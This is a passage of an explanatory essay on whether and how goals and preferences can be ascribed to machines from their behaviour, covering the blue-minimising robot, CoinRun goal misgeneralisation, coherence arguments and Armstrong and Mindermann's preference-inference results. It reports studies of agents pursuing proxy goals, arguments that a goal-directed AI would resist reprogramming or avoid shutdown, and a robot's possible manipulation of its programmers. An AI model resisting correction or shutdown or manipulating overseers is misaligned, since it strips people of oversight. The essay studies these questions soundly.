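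A commenter who favoured control theory, the study of systems that hold a quantity near a set value, thought Alexander had explained too much away. He said that arguing the robot has no goal because it runs a program is like arguing that it has no goal because it consists of atoms. His example was a thermostat, which closes a switch below one temperature and opens it above another, and so keeps the temperature constant when it is installed in a room. If somebody holds a candle near it, the rest of the room gets colder, which is baffling to anyone who doesn't know the thermostat is there. The robot likewise keeps the number of blue objects near zero, provided that laser fire destroys them. A blue object that survives laser fire is a disturbance the robot can't overcome, as a strong enough source of heat would be for the thermostat.

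Alexander replied that a goal has to stay a goal when the context changes. A robot that aimed to kill terrorists would resist a hacker who tried to reprogram it to make cars, because the change would let more terrorists survive. The robot that shoots at blue things would let anybody rewrite its program. This requirement is too strict, because a person can like sugar in tea and still be quite happy for a friend to talk them out of it.

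He was right on a narrower point, though. A thermostat measures the temperature, so what it does next depends on whether the last burst of heating worked. The robot never counts the blue objects or checks the result of a shot. Calling it a blue-minimiser and reading its program lead to different predictions about the hologram, so we can test which is better without first agreeing on what "goal" means.

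Someone else suggested that the robot was minimising the blue it perceives rather than the blue in the world. The reply was that such a robot would shoot its own camera once and then do nothing more.

### A description that splinters

Stuart Armstrong (2021), in *The blue-minimising robot and model splintering*, imagined that engineers had trained the robot instead of writing the rule about blue pixels. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries things out and adjusts itself to earn more reward, and they rewarded the robot for blasting blue objects. It then seems reasonable to call the robot a rather badly designed maximiser.

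Suppose it is the surgical robot, and almost everything blue it has encountered was a cancer cell. As it learns to detect finer features, it finds healthy cells that have taken up the dye, cancer cells that haven't, and dye floating free in the body. The goals "destroy the blue cells" and "destroy the cancer cells" used to require the same shots, but now they require different ones. Armstrong uses the term "model splintering" for when a coarse description that worked under familiar conditions breaks up into finer ones that conflict.

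Armstrong is mainly interested in how a robot might cope with this. It could notice that its reward fits several goals, act cautiously with respect to all of them, and ask its programmers which one they meant. Later it would have to allow for biases in their answers, and for its own growing ability to manipulate them. He says a reinforcement-learning agent wouldn't do any of this naturally, so somebody would have to design it in.

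An observer describing the robot has a similar problem. Until the robot meets a healthy blue cell, we can say equally well that it prefers to destroy blue cells or that it prefers to destroy cancer cells. The two descriptions predict different behaviour when it meets one.

### The philosophers and the stamp collector

The AI-safety researcher Nate Soares tells a story in which some philosophers try to settle such a question by opening the machine, and become more confused. They have found a robot that, whenever they offer it a choice of trinkets, takes the option that leaves it with the most stamps. It ignores dice and bottle caps unless it can soon trade them for stamps, so they call it a stamp collector.

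Then they discover that the robot is a program running on a processor, and that it builds a model of the world from sensors in its eyes and inventory. One of them argues that it can't be a stamp collector after all, because it has access only to its model and not to the real inventory. On this view, it must really be maximising the stamp counter in its memory.

Soares has an experimenter test this. The robot can take one stamp, or take none and have the experimenter add ten to its counter. It takes the stamp. It also takes the stamp when the experimenter offers instead to raise the counter by an unimaginably large number or to set it to its maximum.

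The philosophers still insist that refusing to tamper with the counter must have more "stampyness" than the tampering would have added. When the offers grow, they invent a "micro-stampyness" that the robot gets at the moment of choosing. Soares points out that this doesn't explain the robot's choices, because it only says that the robot prefers to make each one.

Their first mistake was to imagine a little person inside the robot who can reach the memory but not the outside world. The program has no more direct access to its counter than to its inventory, and can affect either only by acting. A better explanation is that the program models the world, predicts how many stamps it would have after each available action, and takes the action with the highest prediction. If the model is roughly accurate, the robot will tend to accumulate stamps. Soares accepts that somebody could build a robot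 that maximises its counter, but that robot would take the ten points, so the two hypotheses make different predictions.

This is a thought experiment in which Soares decides what the robot chooses, so it can't show that a real machine would turn down the ten points. It does show that finding a model or a counter inside a machine doesn't refute the claim that the machine prefers more stamps. Whether the claim is true depends on how the rest of the program uses the model. In the stamp collector, predictions about stamps determine the choice. The blue robot's program contains no predictions, and someone who read it would know without testing it that the hologram would fool the robot.

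### Claims about situations nobody has observed

Saying that the blue robot prefers a world with less blue in it therefore implies many things about what it will do. It will shoot at ordinary blue objects, shoot at the projector rather than the hologram, protect its camera from the lens, try something else if the laser fails, and look for blue things when it can't see any. Someone who says this after watching the robot only in its usual surroundings has evidence for the first of these claims and is assuming the rest.

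Ascribing a preference to a system means making claims about what it would do, mostly in situations the observer hasn't seen. The ascription can therefore be false even if it fits everything the system has done so far. An observer can show that the robot doesn't prefer less blue in the world by testing it with a projector, without looking inside it.

The bundle can also be partly true. In an operating theatre with no holograms, a nurse who thinks of the robot as wanting to get rid of blue cells will mostly predict its behaviour well, and doesn't need to learn its program. The nurse goes wrong only by relying on the description elsewhere, for instance by expecting the robot to object if somebody puts the wrong filter on its camera. It helps to say where the description is supposed to hold. "In this theatre, with this dye, it acts as if it wanted fewer blue cells" is a weaker claim than "it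 wants fewer blue cells", and is more likely to be true.

Adding an exception after each failure makes a description fit the record but doesn't help predict the next case. For example, an observer might say that the robot wants less blue, except where holograms are concerned, and then add another exception for lenses. The philosophers' micro-stampyness has the same fault. A useful correction also predicts something new. "It fires at whatever has a high blue value" accounts for the hologram and the lens, and the observer could have used it to predict the robot's behaviour with the white wall.

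### The coin at the end of the level

Alexander's robot is imaginary, and anyone can read its program in a paragraph. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) found a similar gap between description and behaviour in neural networks they had trained, whose weights nobody could read like a program.

Their best-known agent plays CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Touching the coin gives a reward of 10, the only reward in the game, and ends the level. The researchers trained the agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels for 200 million time steps. In every training level the coin was at the far right, next to a wall.

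The trained agent skilfully reached the end of each level and got the coin. "It wants to get the coin" and "it wants to get to the right-hand end" both predicted this behaviour on every training level. The first description was a natural one, since the agent had only ever been rewarded for getting the coin, but watching more training levels wouldn't have helped to decide between them.

The researchers then put the coin at random places in the level. The agent generally ignored it and carried on to the end, still jumping over obstacles and avoiding enemies. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new environment but uses them to pursue something other than the reward it was trained on.

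The trained agent kept moving right, past the coin, without seeking it out. An agent that does this will still bump into many coins by accident, so how often it gets the coin doesn't by itself show a liking for coins. The paper *CoinRun* (2023) reports that, with the coin moved, an agent that had the same amount of training got the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. It suggests that the 3.63-point difference may come from the trained agent's skill in avoiding monsters and lava and in not getting stuck.

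Langosco and colleagues made a similar comparison by working out how often an agent would miss the coin if it couldn't see the coin. Their agent missed it somewhat less often than that, even when every training level had the coin at the end. So the coin may have had a slight influence, and "it ignores the coin" is also a simplification.

When the researchers placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the agent became much better at going for it, and more randomisation helped further. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* and found that spreading the coins evenly over the rightmost 20 per cent of the level was enough to train an agent that could cope with coins anywhere. The remedy didn't work as easily in a maze game where a mouse had learned to find cheese in the top right corner. When Langosco and colleagues let the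 cheese appear anywhere in a region around the corner, the mouse kept using the location as its guide until the region was quite large.

Agents trained on other games could also be described in more than one way. One learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When researchers offered it a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem 89 per cent of the time, so its choice depended more on colour than on shape. Another agent was trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. It earned reward for opening chests, and each chest took one key. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Keys had been scarce in training, so an agent that gathered them had done well.

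### To the right, or to the wall?

If the CoinRun agent wasn't after the coin, it could have had at least two other goals, such as moving right or reaching the wall where the coin used to be. These two goals would lead to different behaviour if the agent could walk through the wall. Langosco and colleagues built such a wall, and the agent went through it all 114 times it got there.

The researchers also examined the agent's critic, the part that estimates how much reward lies ahead. A separate part, the actor, chooses the moves. They ran the critic on 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a coin. Its estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. In the levels with the permeable wall, the estimate peaked when the agent was just to the left of the wall and fell after the agent had gone through.

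The critic's estimate represents something about the level, and it helped to shape the actor during training, but the actor doesn't use it to choose moves. Anyone who took the estimate for the agent's preference would therefore have wrongly expected the agent to stop at the wall or come back. Soares's philosophers made a similar mistake when they found a number inside the robot and assumed that the robot was trying to raise it.

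The game agent may have "move right" as a goal, or it may only be executing behaviour as the robot does, with a rule for running and jumping instead of one for shooting. Langosco and colleagues give a definition that depends on which of these descriptions better predicts what the system does. They adopt a method that classes a system as an "agent" if its path is more probable assuming it is pursuing some reward, and as a "device" if the path is more probable assuming it is following some arbitrary rule from observations to actions. An agent's goal has misgeneralised if the agent earns little reward in the new environment but still counts as an agent there.

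They tried the definition on a 20-by-20 grid. A path that headed efficiently for where the goal used to be got a 0.9999 probability of coming from an agent. A path that wandered at random until it hit a memorised route got 0.07. The researchers constructed these paths to illustrate the different cases, rather than taking them from trained networks. They say the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, and they didn't carry it out for CoinRun. The judgement that the CoinRun agent is pursuing a goal at all is based on how competently it gets past obstacles. It does better than the blue robot on the commenter's test of varied means for a constant end.

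The definition also explains Alexander's contrast. His robot follows a rule that maps what its camera registers to what its laser does, so it is a device in this sense, and the device hypothesis better predicts how the robot responds to the hologram.

### How far behaviour narrows the possibilities

Researchers saw the CoinRun agent run past the coin only after they moved it. Often nobody can run an equivalent test, because the new situation would be dangerous or hasn't arisen yet. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) works out how much an observer could predict about an agent in a new environment, given unlimited data from the old one.

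They assume that the agent acts as if it had a world model, which they represent as a structural causal model. This is a set of equations that determine each variable from its causes and hidden factors, and that can also be used to work out what would happen if somebody forced a variable to take some value. They stress that the equations describe only the agent's behaviour, not its architecture. In that sense, the world model is the observer's abstraction, like the preferences that economists derive from choices.

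Their main results need three more assumptions. The agent is "grounded", meaning that its beliefs about the effects of each decision in the old environment match the real effects. It chooses the decision with the highest expected utility according to its model. The observer can see the agent's utility, on a scale from 0 to 1, along with the decisions and the circumstances. The observer wants to know the preference gap between two decisions in the new environment, which is the expected utility of the first minus that of the second, according to the agent's model. Many models fit the same data, so the observer works out the smallest gap that any of them allows. If this is above zero, the agent is certain to reject the second decision.

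One of their examples is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, which I will call A and B.

Forty per cent of the patients have a certain blood-pressure reading. Treatment A works for all of them, and treatment B for half. Across all patients, A works for 60 per cent and B for 40 per cent, so the AI chooses A.

Now a hospital wants to use the AI for people who take a second drug, which gives everyone that reading. Nothing changes for the 40 per cent who would have had it anyway. For the other 60 per cent, nobody has seen what either treatment does once the drug has altered their blood pressure. A might work for 40 to 100 per cent of all patients, and B for 20 to 80 per cent. A's success rate minus B's is therefore between 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4 and 1 − 0.2 = 0.8.

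Bellot and colleagues give two models that both reproduce the data exactly. In one, A works for 80 per cent of the patients on the second drug and B for 20 per cent. In the other, A works for 40 per cent and B for 80 per cent. An AI with the first model will keep choosing A, while an AI with the second will switch to B. The observer cannot tell from any record of past treatments which model this AI has.

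In a case like this, with no further information about the patient, the smallest possible gap in favour of A is

P(reading and success, under A) + P(reading and failure, under B) − 1.

Here the sum is 0.4 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.4. If 90 per cent of patients had the reading to begin with, and among them A worked for 90 per cent and B for 20 per cent, the sum would be 0.81 + 0.72 − 1 = 0.53, and the observer could be sure that the AI would choose A. If fewer than half had the reading, no results could make the sum positive. The condition is also necessary, because whenever it fails for a pair of decisions, some model that fits the data ranks them the other way.

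The bounds depend on what the observer knows. The table gives the smallest possible gap in favour of each treatment, where −1 means the data rule nothing out.

| What the observer assumes | Gap in favour of A, at least | Gap in favour of B, at least |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's beliefs match the old environment exactly | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Its beliefs may be off by up to 0.1 (total variation distance) | −0.55 | −0.88 |
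| It pursues a proxy that agrees with at least 90 per cent of real successes | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| 90 per cent of the new patients have the reading, for unknown reasons | −0.55 | −1 |
| Something about blood pressure has changed, but nobody knows what | −1 | −1 |

Data from several environments tighten the bounds. So does knowing about the causal structure, for example that no hidden factor affects both blood pressure and recovery. An agent that ignores small differences in utility is harder to predict, because the gap has to exceed some threshold above zero.

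CoinRun is close to the worst case. If a whole run through a level counts as a single decision, a coin in the middle of the level had no chance of occurring in training, so both probabilities in the formula are zero and the smallest gap is −1. Even with the coin moved in 2 per cent of levels, the formula gives −0.96 at best. Yet moving it in that 2 per cent changed the agent's behaviour a great deal. The bounds cover every model that fits the data, whereas a real network learns some patterns much more readily than others. An observer who knows which patterns those are may predict the network's behaviour well, even without a guarantee from the bounds.

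CoinRun also breaks the assumption that the observer can see the agent's utility. The agent was rewarded for getting the coin but behaved as if its utility lay elsewhere. Bellot and colleagues consider agents that have taken on such a proxy, and find that if nothing is known about how the proxy relates to the observed utility, the gap is unconstrained. So two agents may behave differently in a new environment because they believe different things about it or because they want different things, and their earlier behaviour may be consistent with either explanation.

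Observing an AI's behaviour, for however long, can't settle some questions, such as whether the AI regards its own decisions as fair. Here, a decision is fair if, by the AI's own model, a patient from one group would have done just as well had they belonged to another. Bellot and colleagues prove that the possible values of the difference between these two outcomes always span a range of width 1 that includes zero. An observer can therefore never establish from behaviour alone that the AI considers a decision unfair, or that it considers it nearly fair. They see their results as a reason to design or infer agents' world models instead of relying on records of past behaviour.

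## A twitching robot that counts as a perfect maximiser

Whatever a system does, an observer can find a utility function that it maximises. The AI-safety researcher Rohin Shah gives a recipe for finding one in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018), and uses a robot that only twitches as an example. Suppose the robot's motors follow a fixed list of random numbers, so that it jerks left or right at each step regardless of its surroundings. By Shah's recipe, the robot is a perfect maximiser of expected utility.

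Write h for the robot's history, meaning everything it has observed and done so far, and π(h) for the action it takes after that history. π is the robot's policy, the rule that takes its situation to its action. Now define

U(h, a) = 1 if a = π(h), and 0 otherwise.

If the list begins left, left, right, the robot earns 3 in its first three steps. A robot that twitched left a third time would earn only 2. No other behaviour can earn more than the robot's own, because the robot earns the maximum at every step.

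The recipe needs a change if a twitch can end the robot's run early. Suppose the third twitch tips it off a table and ends its run with 3 points. If it twitched left instead, it would miss one point but stay on the table, where it could earn seven more by going back to its list, for a total of 9. To fix this, we can give the robot no points after it first departs from its policy. Twitching left then leaves it with 2 points, so falling off the table gives it the highest possible score.

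The observer constructed U by copying the robot's behaviour, so the perfect fit isn't evidence that the robot has a goal. The same method works for a bottle cap, or for a program that always picks the option labelled "A". U also can't be used to predict behaviour, because the observer has to find out what the robot would do after a new history before working out which action U ranks highest.

Shah was criticising an argument that advanced AI would be dangerous. According to coherence arguments, an agent whose choices violate the axioms of expected utility will sometimes give up things it values and get nothing in return, as the stamp collector did with her 30 cents. Some people inferred that a highly intelligent AI would avoid such losses and so would maximise expected utility. They concluded that it would be dangerous, because an agent with almost any goal has reason to acquire resources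 and avoid being switched off. The twitching robot maximises expected utility but does neither of these things. A robot that wanted to twitch as often as possible would guard against breaking down and might hoard spare parts, but if the twitching robot breaks down, U turns out to have assigned the highest utility to breaking down at that moment.

Shah argues that anyone who expects advanced AI to have goals needs a further reason, such as the kind of system people will want to build. He doesn't conclude that advanced AI will lack goals. He expects a system that explicitly represents and maximises a utility function to be goal-directed most of the time, because only fairly simple functions can be represented explicitly.

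Some utility functions can be tested, even though U is compatible with anything the twitching robot does. For example, an observer fitted the numbers 1, 0.6 and 0 to a program's choices among a sentence, a paragraph and a page. Those numbers predicted which of two new gambles the program would choose, and the prediction would have been wrong if the program had chosen the other one.

### What the utility is about

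The recipe works because it lets utility depend on the whole history. A traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home ends up where she started with less money, but the airline hasn't exploited her if she wanted a few days in Paris. Likewise, the stamp collector may have wanted an afternoon of swapping stamps. If every outcome is an entire history, no outcome occurs twice, so an observer can never show that an agent's choices form a cycle.

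In *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024), John Wentworth and David Lorell analyse an agent that acts for a fixed number of steps in a world without chance, where utility depends only on the final state and not on the history. Suppose the states are three rooms, and a robot can get from any room to any other in a single step. The twitching robot stays in whichever room somebody puts it. If it maximises the value of the room it ends up in, the kitchen must be worth at least as much as the hall, because the robot stays in the kitchen when it could move to the hall. It also stays in the hall when it could move to the kitchen, so the two rooms must have the same value. The same reasoning applies to the study. Since all three rooms have the same value, every possible policy is optimal, and being a maximiser doesn't distinguish this robot from one that behaves differently.

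The theorem covers all policies in this setting. Some policies choose one final state over another from one starting point and the reverse from another. If such conflicts link all the final states, directly or in a chain, the policy is optimal only when all of them have equal value. Every other policy is optimal for some unequal values.

To apply this, an observer has to know what the robot would do in rooms it hasn't been in. If it has only been in the kitchen, "it prefers the kitchen" fits its behaviour. Even knowing what the robot would do in every situation isn't enough, because Shah's recipe already starts from a complete policy. The observer must also say what the utility is about before the claim that the robot is a maximiser can fail.

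Wentworth and Lorell compare this to electric fields. Charges in the right positions can produce any field, but in a vacuum, away from the charges, a field has to satisfy much stricter equations. Likewise, an agent that cares about its own next movement could do anything, but an agent that cares about a distant result has to act now in ways that bring it about.

A commenter objected that this assumes most of what coherence arguments are supposed to prove, because someone has to decide which states matter, and anything counts as an optimiser if the states are described strangely enough. Shah sees no reason to assume that an AI will care about snapshots of the world rather than histories. He adds that snapshots can't capture everything we're interested in, such as a few days in Paris. These objections are a serious problem for someone who wants to predict what future AI systems will be like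 from intelligence alone, but less so for an observer with a particular robot, who can propose that it cares about which room it is in, test that, and then propose something else.

Even with the outcomes fixed, an agent may have no utility function. Elliott Thornley argues that no theorem shows that an agent must either act as an expected-utility maximiser or risk losing out by its own standards. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem isn't about losses, and the theorems about losses either concern only beliefs or assume that the agent's preferences are complete. An agent with incomplete preferences can escape the money pump meant to exploit them. Suppose a program has no preference between a paragraph and a page, even if the paragraph has a typo. It might swap a clean paragraph for a page, then swap the page for the same paragraph with a typo, and end up worse off. It can avoid this by never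 choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down, and Thornley shows that, if it knows which swaps are coming, this policy never requires it to act against its preferences. Defenders of the money pump reply that the program has no reason to consider the clean paragraph at the second swap, because it is no longer on offer. But this reply is about what is rational, and Thornley's argument requires only that a capable agent might follow such a policy.

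His discussion also provides a test for incompleteness, which a single forced choice can't reveal. An agent that is indifferent between a paragraph and a page will choose whichever one somebody improves slightly, but if it doesn't rank them at all, a slight improvement to either may make no difference to its choice.

### Pressure towards coherence

Katja Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, objects that Shah's argument concerns only what is logically possible. If any behaviour is consistent with maximising expected utility, then coherence can't rule out any behaviour, but it may still make some behaviours much more likely than others.

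Her second objection is that a system can look coherent without being so. Suppose an assistant program buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades it to $7 a week to add morning classes, and then saves $1 a week by accepting a deal that restricts the user to evenings. The user now pays $6 a week for less access than the original $5 membership gave. An observer could say that the program wanted exactly this sequence of purchases, or that it likes agreeing to things. But suppose it actually prefers that the user have a membership, have a better one, and have more money, and it weighs these preferences inconsistently from one decision to the next. Then the program has a reason to change, and its makers and users have a reason to change it, even if an observer could describe its purchases as coherent.

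Grace illustrates the difference between looking coherent and being coherent with two parked cars. In the first, a couple are enjoying sitting there. In the second, one partner wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. Neither car is moving, but the second is more likely to drive off eventually.

She also guesses that if a creature sometimes values a red ball at ten blue balls and sometimes at fifteen, the pressure to be consistent will probably leave it valuing a red ball at about twelve. It is unlikely to end up wanting one particular sequence of red and blue balls, or something unrelated to balls. She expects the creature to stay much the same but waste less, and so be better at getting what it already wanted.

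The objection about probability is plainly right. The objection about hidden incoherence requires preferences to be something inside the system, separate from its behaviour, and Grace is unsure what they would be. She suggests in a footnote that whether an internal feature counts as a preference may depend on whether it tends to produce actions that favour certain outcomes across a range of circumstances. This test is largely behavioural, so an observer who doubts that the gym program wanted its odd sequence of purchases could apply it from outside, for example by changing the order of the offers.

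Grace acknowledges that nobody knows how strong the pressure is, and that hundreds of thousands of years haven't made humans coherent. She also says that coherence arguments don't obviously apply to a creature that has no preferences beyond a tendency to behave in certain ways. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) likewise finds some pressure towards goal-directedness in a system that starts with a minimal amount of it. The twitching robot has no goal-directedness, and its list of random numbers contains nothing that could conflict with anything else, so it will keep twitching.

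### Counting the bits

Ronny Fernandez's reply, *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, is more useful to someone watching a particular machine. He accepts that everything maximises some utility function, and asks when it is a good idea to model something that way. Doing so might save time, as it does when somebody predicts a chess program's next move, or it might give a shorter description. A program could predict the twitching robot by printing "twitch" over and over. A program that modelled the whole world, worked out the consequences of every possible movement, and picked the one that scores highest under U would be longer and predict no better.

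This is Dennett's test for a real pattern with a planner added, and a small example shows how many bits the planner adds. Suppose a robot moves around a 10 by 10 grid and can go up, down, left or right from each cell. A complete table of its policy lists one of these four moves for each of the 100 cells. Each entry takes log₂ 4 = 2 bits, so the table takes 200 bits.

Now suppose the robot always takes a shortest route to a charging dock. Specifying which of the 100 cells holds the dock takes log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits, which rounds up to 7. The description also needs a planner, a procedure that takes a goal and returns the moves that lead to it. The goal-based description is therefore shorter than the 200-bit table only if the planner takes fewer than 193 bits, about 24 characters of ordinary text. Few programming languages could express a search for the shortest route in so little space.

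Taking a shortest route also doesn't determine every move. In a grid without inner walls, the robot has two equally good first moves from each of the 9 × 9 = 81 cells outside the dock's row and column. If its choices in those cells follow no rule, recording them takes another 81 bits, which leaves 112 bits for the planner.

The planner becomes worthwhile when the observer can reuse it. Suppose the planner takes 1,000 bits, and the robot finds the dock in a series of mazes, each with the dock in a new place and only one shortest route from each cell. Both descriptions take the layout of the mazes as given. Each maze adds 200 bits to the tables and 7 bits to the goal description. For five mazes, the tables take 1,000 bits and the goal description takes 1,035. For six mazes, they take 1,200 and 1,042, and for twenty, 4,000 and 1,140. The goal description also predicts what the robot will do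 in the twenty-first maze, about which the tables contain no information.

Repetition can also shorten descriptions that don't mention a goal. If the robot moves right from every cell of every maze, an observer can write "right" once instead of filling in a table. "It wants to reach the right-hand wall" would predict the same moves but would also need a planner. The goal description therefore has to be shorter than the shortest description without a goal, which may be much shorter than a table.

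For the twitching robot, the goal description can never be shorter than the policy description. The definition of U refers to π(h), so a description of U has to include the policy. It also needs the rule that turns the policy into utilities, and the goal description must then add the instruction to choose the action with the highest utility, which only recovers the original policy. If the list of random numbers takes 500 bits, the description through U takes 500 bits plus the bits needed for the rule and the instruction, however long anyone watches the robot.

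Fernandez notes that the length of a description depends on the programming language. The lengths in two languages can differ by at most a fixed amount, the length of a program that translates one language into the other, and he considers this a tolerable defect. But when the decision depends on 193 bits, that amount can easily reverse it. In a language with a built-in command for finding shortest routes, the planner needs very little code, and the robot counts as goal-directed after one maze instead of the several needed without that command. The choice of language stops mattering only when the number of mazes is large.

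In his answer to Fernandez, Shah raised a difficulty with the version of the test that depends on the observer. Many of his relatives treat their laptops as if they had goals, and this may be the best model available to people without technical knowledge. It would be odd if they therefore had to worry that the laptops might take over the world. Counting bits avoids this problem because it compares the best possible descriptions, not just those a particular person can think of. Another commenter pointed out that the test may not save any work. To find out whether a maximiser is the best model of a system, somebody has to calculate what the system does and compare it with what various maximisers would do, and by then they can probably see directly whether the system does anything alarming.

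### Splitting a policy into a planner and a reward

The bits in the maze example measured a goal and a planner together. To learn what the robot prefers, an observer has to separate them, and description length helps much less with that. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, studied this problem in humans, who often fail to get what they want. Someone who misses a train may have wanted to miss it, or may be bad at catching trains.

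In their formalism, a reward function R assigns a number between −1 and 1 to each action in each state. A planner p is any function that maps reward functions to policies, so it includes all of the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. A pair (p, R) is compatible with a policy π if p(R) = π. The observer already knows the environment and the whole policy, so further observation can't add anything. The CoinRun case was different, because researchers could learn more about the agent by moving the coin.

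Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner that maps R to π. To prove this, let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives, so that p(R) = π. The robot that goes to its dock may therefore want to be at the dock, in the opposite corner or anywhere else, if its planner ignores its reward function.

Economists and AI researchers already knew that behaviour doesn't completely determine a reward function. Rewards, like utilities, can be rescaled, but this is harmless because the ranking stays the same. Different reward functions can also produce the same behaviour in one environment. If the agent always acts optimally, an observer can resolve this ambiguity by watching it in enough environments. Armstrong and Mindermann add a third ambiguity, which arises when the agent may be irrational. Watching the agent in more environments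 won't necessarily remove it, however many are used.

Misjudging what an agent wants could be a serious problem for someone who wants to help it. Suppose an assistant can move the dock closer to the robot or take it away. If the robot wants the dock, moving it closer is worth 1 and taking it away is worth −1. If the robot wants to avoid the dock, the values are reversed. The wrong choice is therefore 2 worse than the best one. Tossing a coin gives an average of 0, which is 1 short of the best choice in either case. That is half the maximum loss, and no policy has a lower average loss in its worst case. Armstrong and Mindermann use a general result of this kind from earlier work on corrupted rewards, which shows that for any policy the assistant might follow, some reward function makes its loss at least half as large as the worst possible.

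### Why the simplest pair may be the wrong one

Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't rule out every unhelpful one, though it is a natural way to reject far-fetched explanations, such as that a robot wants to be on the moon and has a planner that happens to take it to its dock. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object, and show that several unhelpful pairs are about as simple as any pair can be.

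In one of them, the agent has no preferences. The reward is zero everywhere, and the planner always returns π. In another, the agent gets a reward of 1 for doing what π prescribes and 0 otherwise, and a greedy planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward. This is Shah's recipe with the current state in place of the history. In the last, the agent gets −1 for doing what π prescribes and 0 otherwise, and the planner always picks the action with the lowest reward.

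To see why these pairs are simple, start with the shortest program for any compatible pair (p, R). Applying p to R gives the policy π, and this takes only a short extra instruction. Another short instruction turns π into a reflex and sets the reward to zero. If the extra instructions take at most c bits, then

K(reflex, 0) ≤ K(p, R) + c,

where K is the length of the shortest program. The argument for the other two pairs is the same. It assumes a reasonable programming language, in which c is small. Somebody could design a language that expresses the right answer as the single digit 0 and everything else at enormous length, but they would need to know the right answer first.

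A similar argument shows that simplicity can barely tell a preference from its opposite. Define −p as the planner that does with any reward what p would do with the negative of that reward. Then

(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π.

So the robot that goes to its dock may want to be there and be good at planning, or it may want to keep away and plan as badly as possible. The second description is two minus signs longer than the first. The noisy model of choice that AI researchers use has the same symmetry. Its predictions depend only on expected utility multiplied by β, the number that sets how reliably the agent picks the better option, so they don't change if β and the utility function both switch signs. Researchers get sensible preferences from the model because they assume β is positive.

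The minus signs make the reversed description longer. If they add four bits, someone who halves the probability of a hypothesis for every additional bit will consider the sensible description 16 times as likely as the reversed one. But the odds will still be 16 to 1 after a lifetime of observation, because both descriptions predict the same behaviour. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* makes this point with two versions of general relativity that agree in all their predictions. It makes no difference to a physicist which version is right, but it matters which description of preferences is right if someone intends to satisfy them, because the assistant should bring the dock closer under one description and take it away under the other.

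Critics have replied that the same argument would show that physicists can't use simplicity to find the laws of nature. Physicists explain the history of the universe by laws and initial conditions, but one could instead pair almost empty initial conditions with a "law" that lists everything that happens. This pair would also be only slightly longer than the shortest one, yet few people accept that conclusion about physics. The unhelpful pairs come within c bits of the shortest one, but if the shortest is the pair that people would consider reasonable, anyone who strictly prefers the simplest pair will still choose it.

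The reply is good as far as the proof goes. Armstrong and Mindermann also need the claim that, for humans, the reasonable pair is not close to the shortest, which they call a conjecture. Their main evidence is that human bias takes a lot of information to describe. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable pair has to specify how much of each price was bias and how much was a liking for chocolate. A description of a reflex doesn't have to specify any of this, since a reflex has no biases. They also point out that people disagree about which choices are rational, both between and within cultures, and that some change their minds when they hear an argument for the other side.

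Their critics answer that a pair can contain a lot of information about bias and still be the shortest way to produce the behaviour, so the conjecture remains open for people. It looks false for the robot with the dock, whose planner has no biases to specify. If the planner and the goal are the shortest description of what the robot does in twenty mazes, then turning that description into a reflex adds a few bits and removes nothing. However, putting a minus sign on both the planner and the goal still gives the same behaviour, so two opposite preferences remain almost equally simple.

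### Preference as a stance

In *Preferences as an instinctive stance*, Armstrong concludes that "agent A has preferences R" is an interpretation that somebody chooses for a purpose, not a fact about the world. He was answering a reader who thought simplicity might work better for physical people than for abstract pairs, since a person who competently pursues good outcomes seems simpler than one who pursues bad outcomes with perfect incompetence.

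Armstrong thinks the first description seems simpler because of how human minds work. Evolution has given people what he calls an empathy machine, which models others as being like oneself. People even apply it to the weather, which they then explain with gods. "Thor is angry" is a much more complicated theory of lightning than electromagnetism, but people find it easier to think. The empathy machine predicts other humans quite well because people's goals, their views of their own goals and their expectations of one another all evolved together. Armstrong argues that an AI without it could watch every video feed in the world, predict everybody perfectly, and conclude that humans are fully rational, without being wrong.

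This is more radical than Dennett's position. Dennett allowed that two observers may ascribe different beliefs and desires to the same system, but only if each has found a real pattern, and he held that each will get some predictions wrong. Armstrong's competing descriptions get every prediction right, even when they ascribe opposite preferences.

The reversed pair may not really be two descriptions. Some engineers write programs that maximise a reward, and others write programs that minimise a cost. If the cost is the reward with its sign changed, both programs make the robot do the same things, and nobody thinks the second robot is bad at getting what it wants. People would say that both robots prefer the dock, because by "prefers" they mean roughly what the system reliably brings about when it can. On this usage, the reversed description misuses the word rather than offering a rival hypothesis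 about the robot. Armstrong could accept this and reply that the convention comes from the people who use the word, not from the robot.

The convention also works only for competent systems. If a chess program loses every game, an observer can't assume that it prefers whatever it brings about. It may be bad at chess, or it may be good at the variant in which the aim is to lose. If its mistakes are bad enough, its losses look the same in both cases, but someone who wants to help it has to know whether to suggest moves that win or moves that lose.

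### What breaks the tie

People often agree about what others want and where others are being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation. They call these normative assumptions, since the assumptions concern what counts as approximately rational and which rewards are likely. They connect this to David Hume's argument that one can't derive what ought to be from what is.

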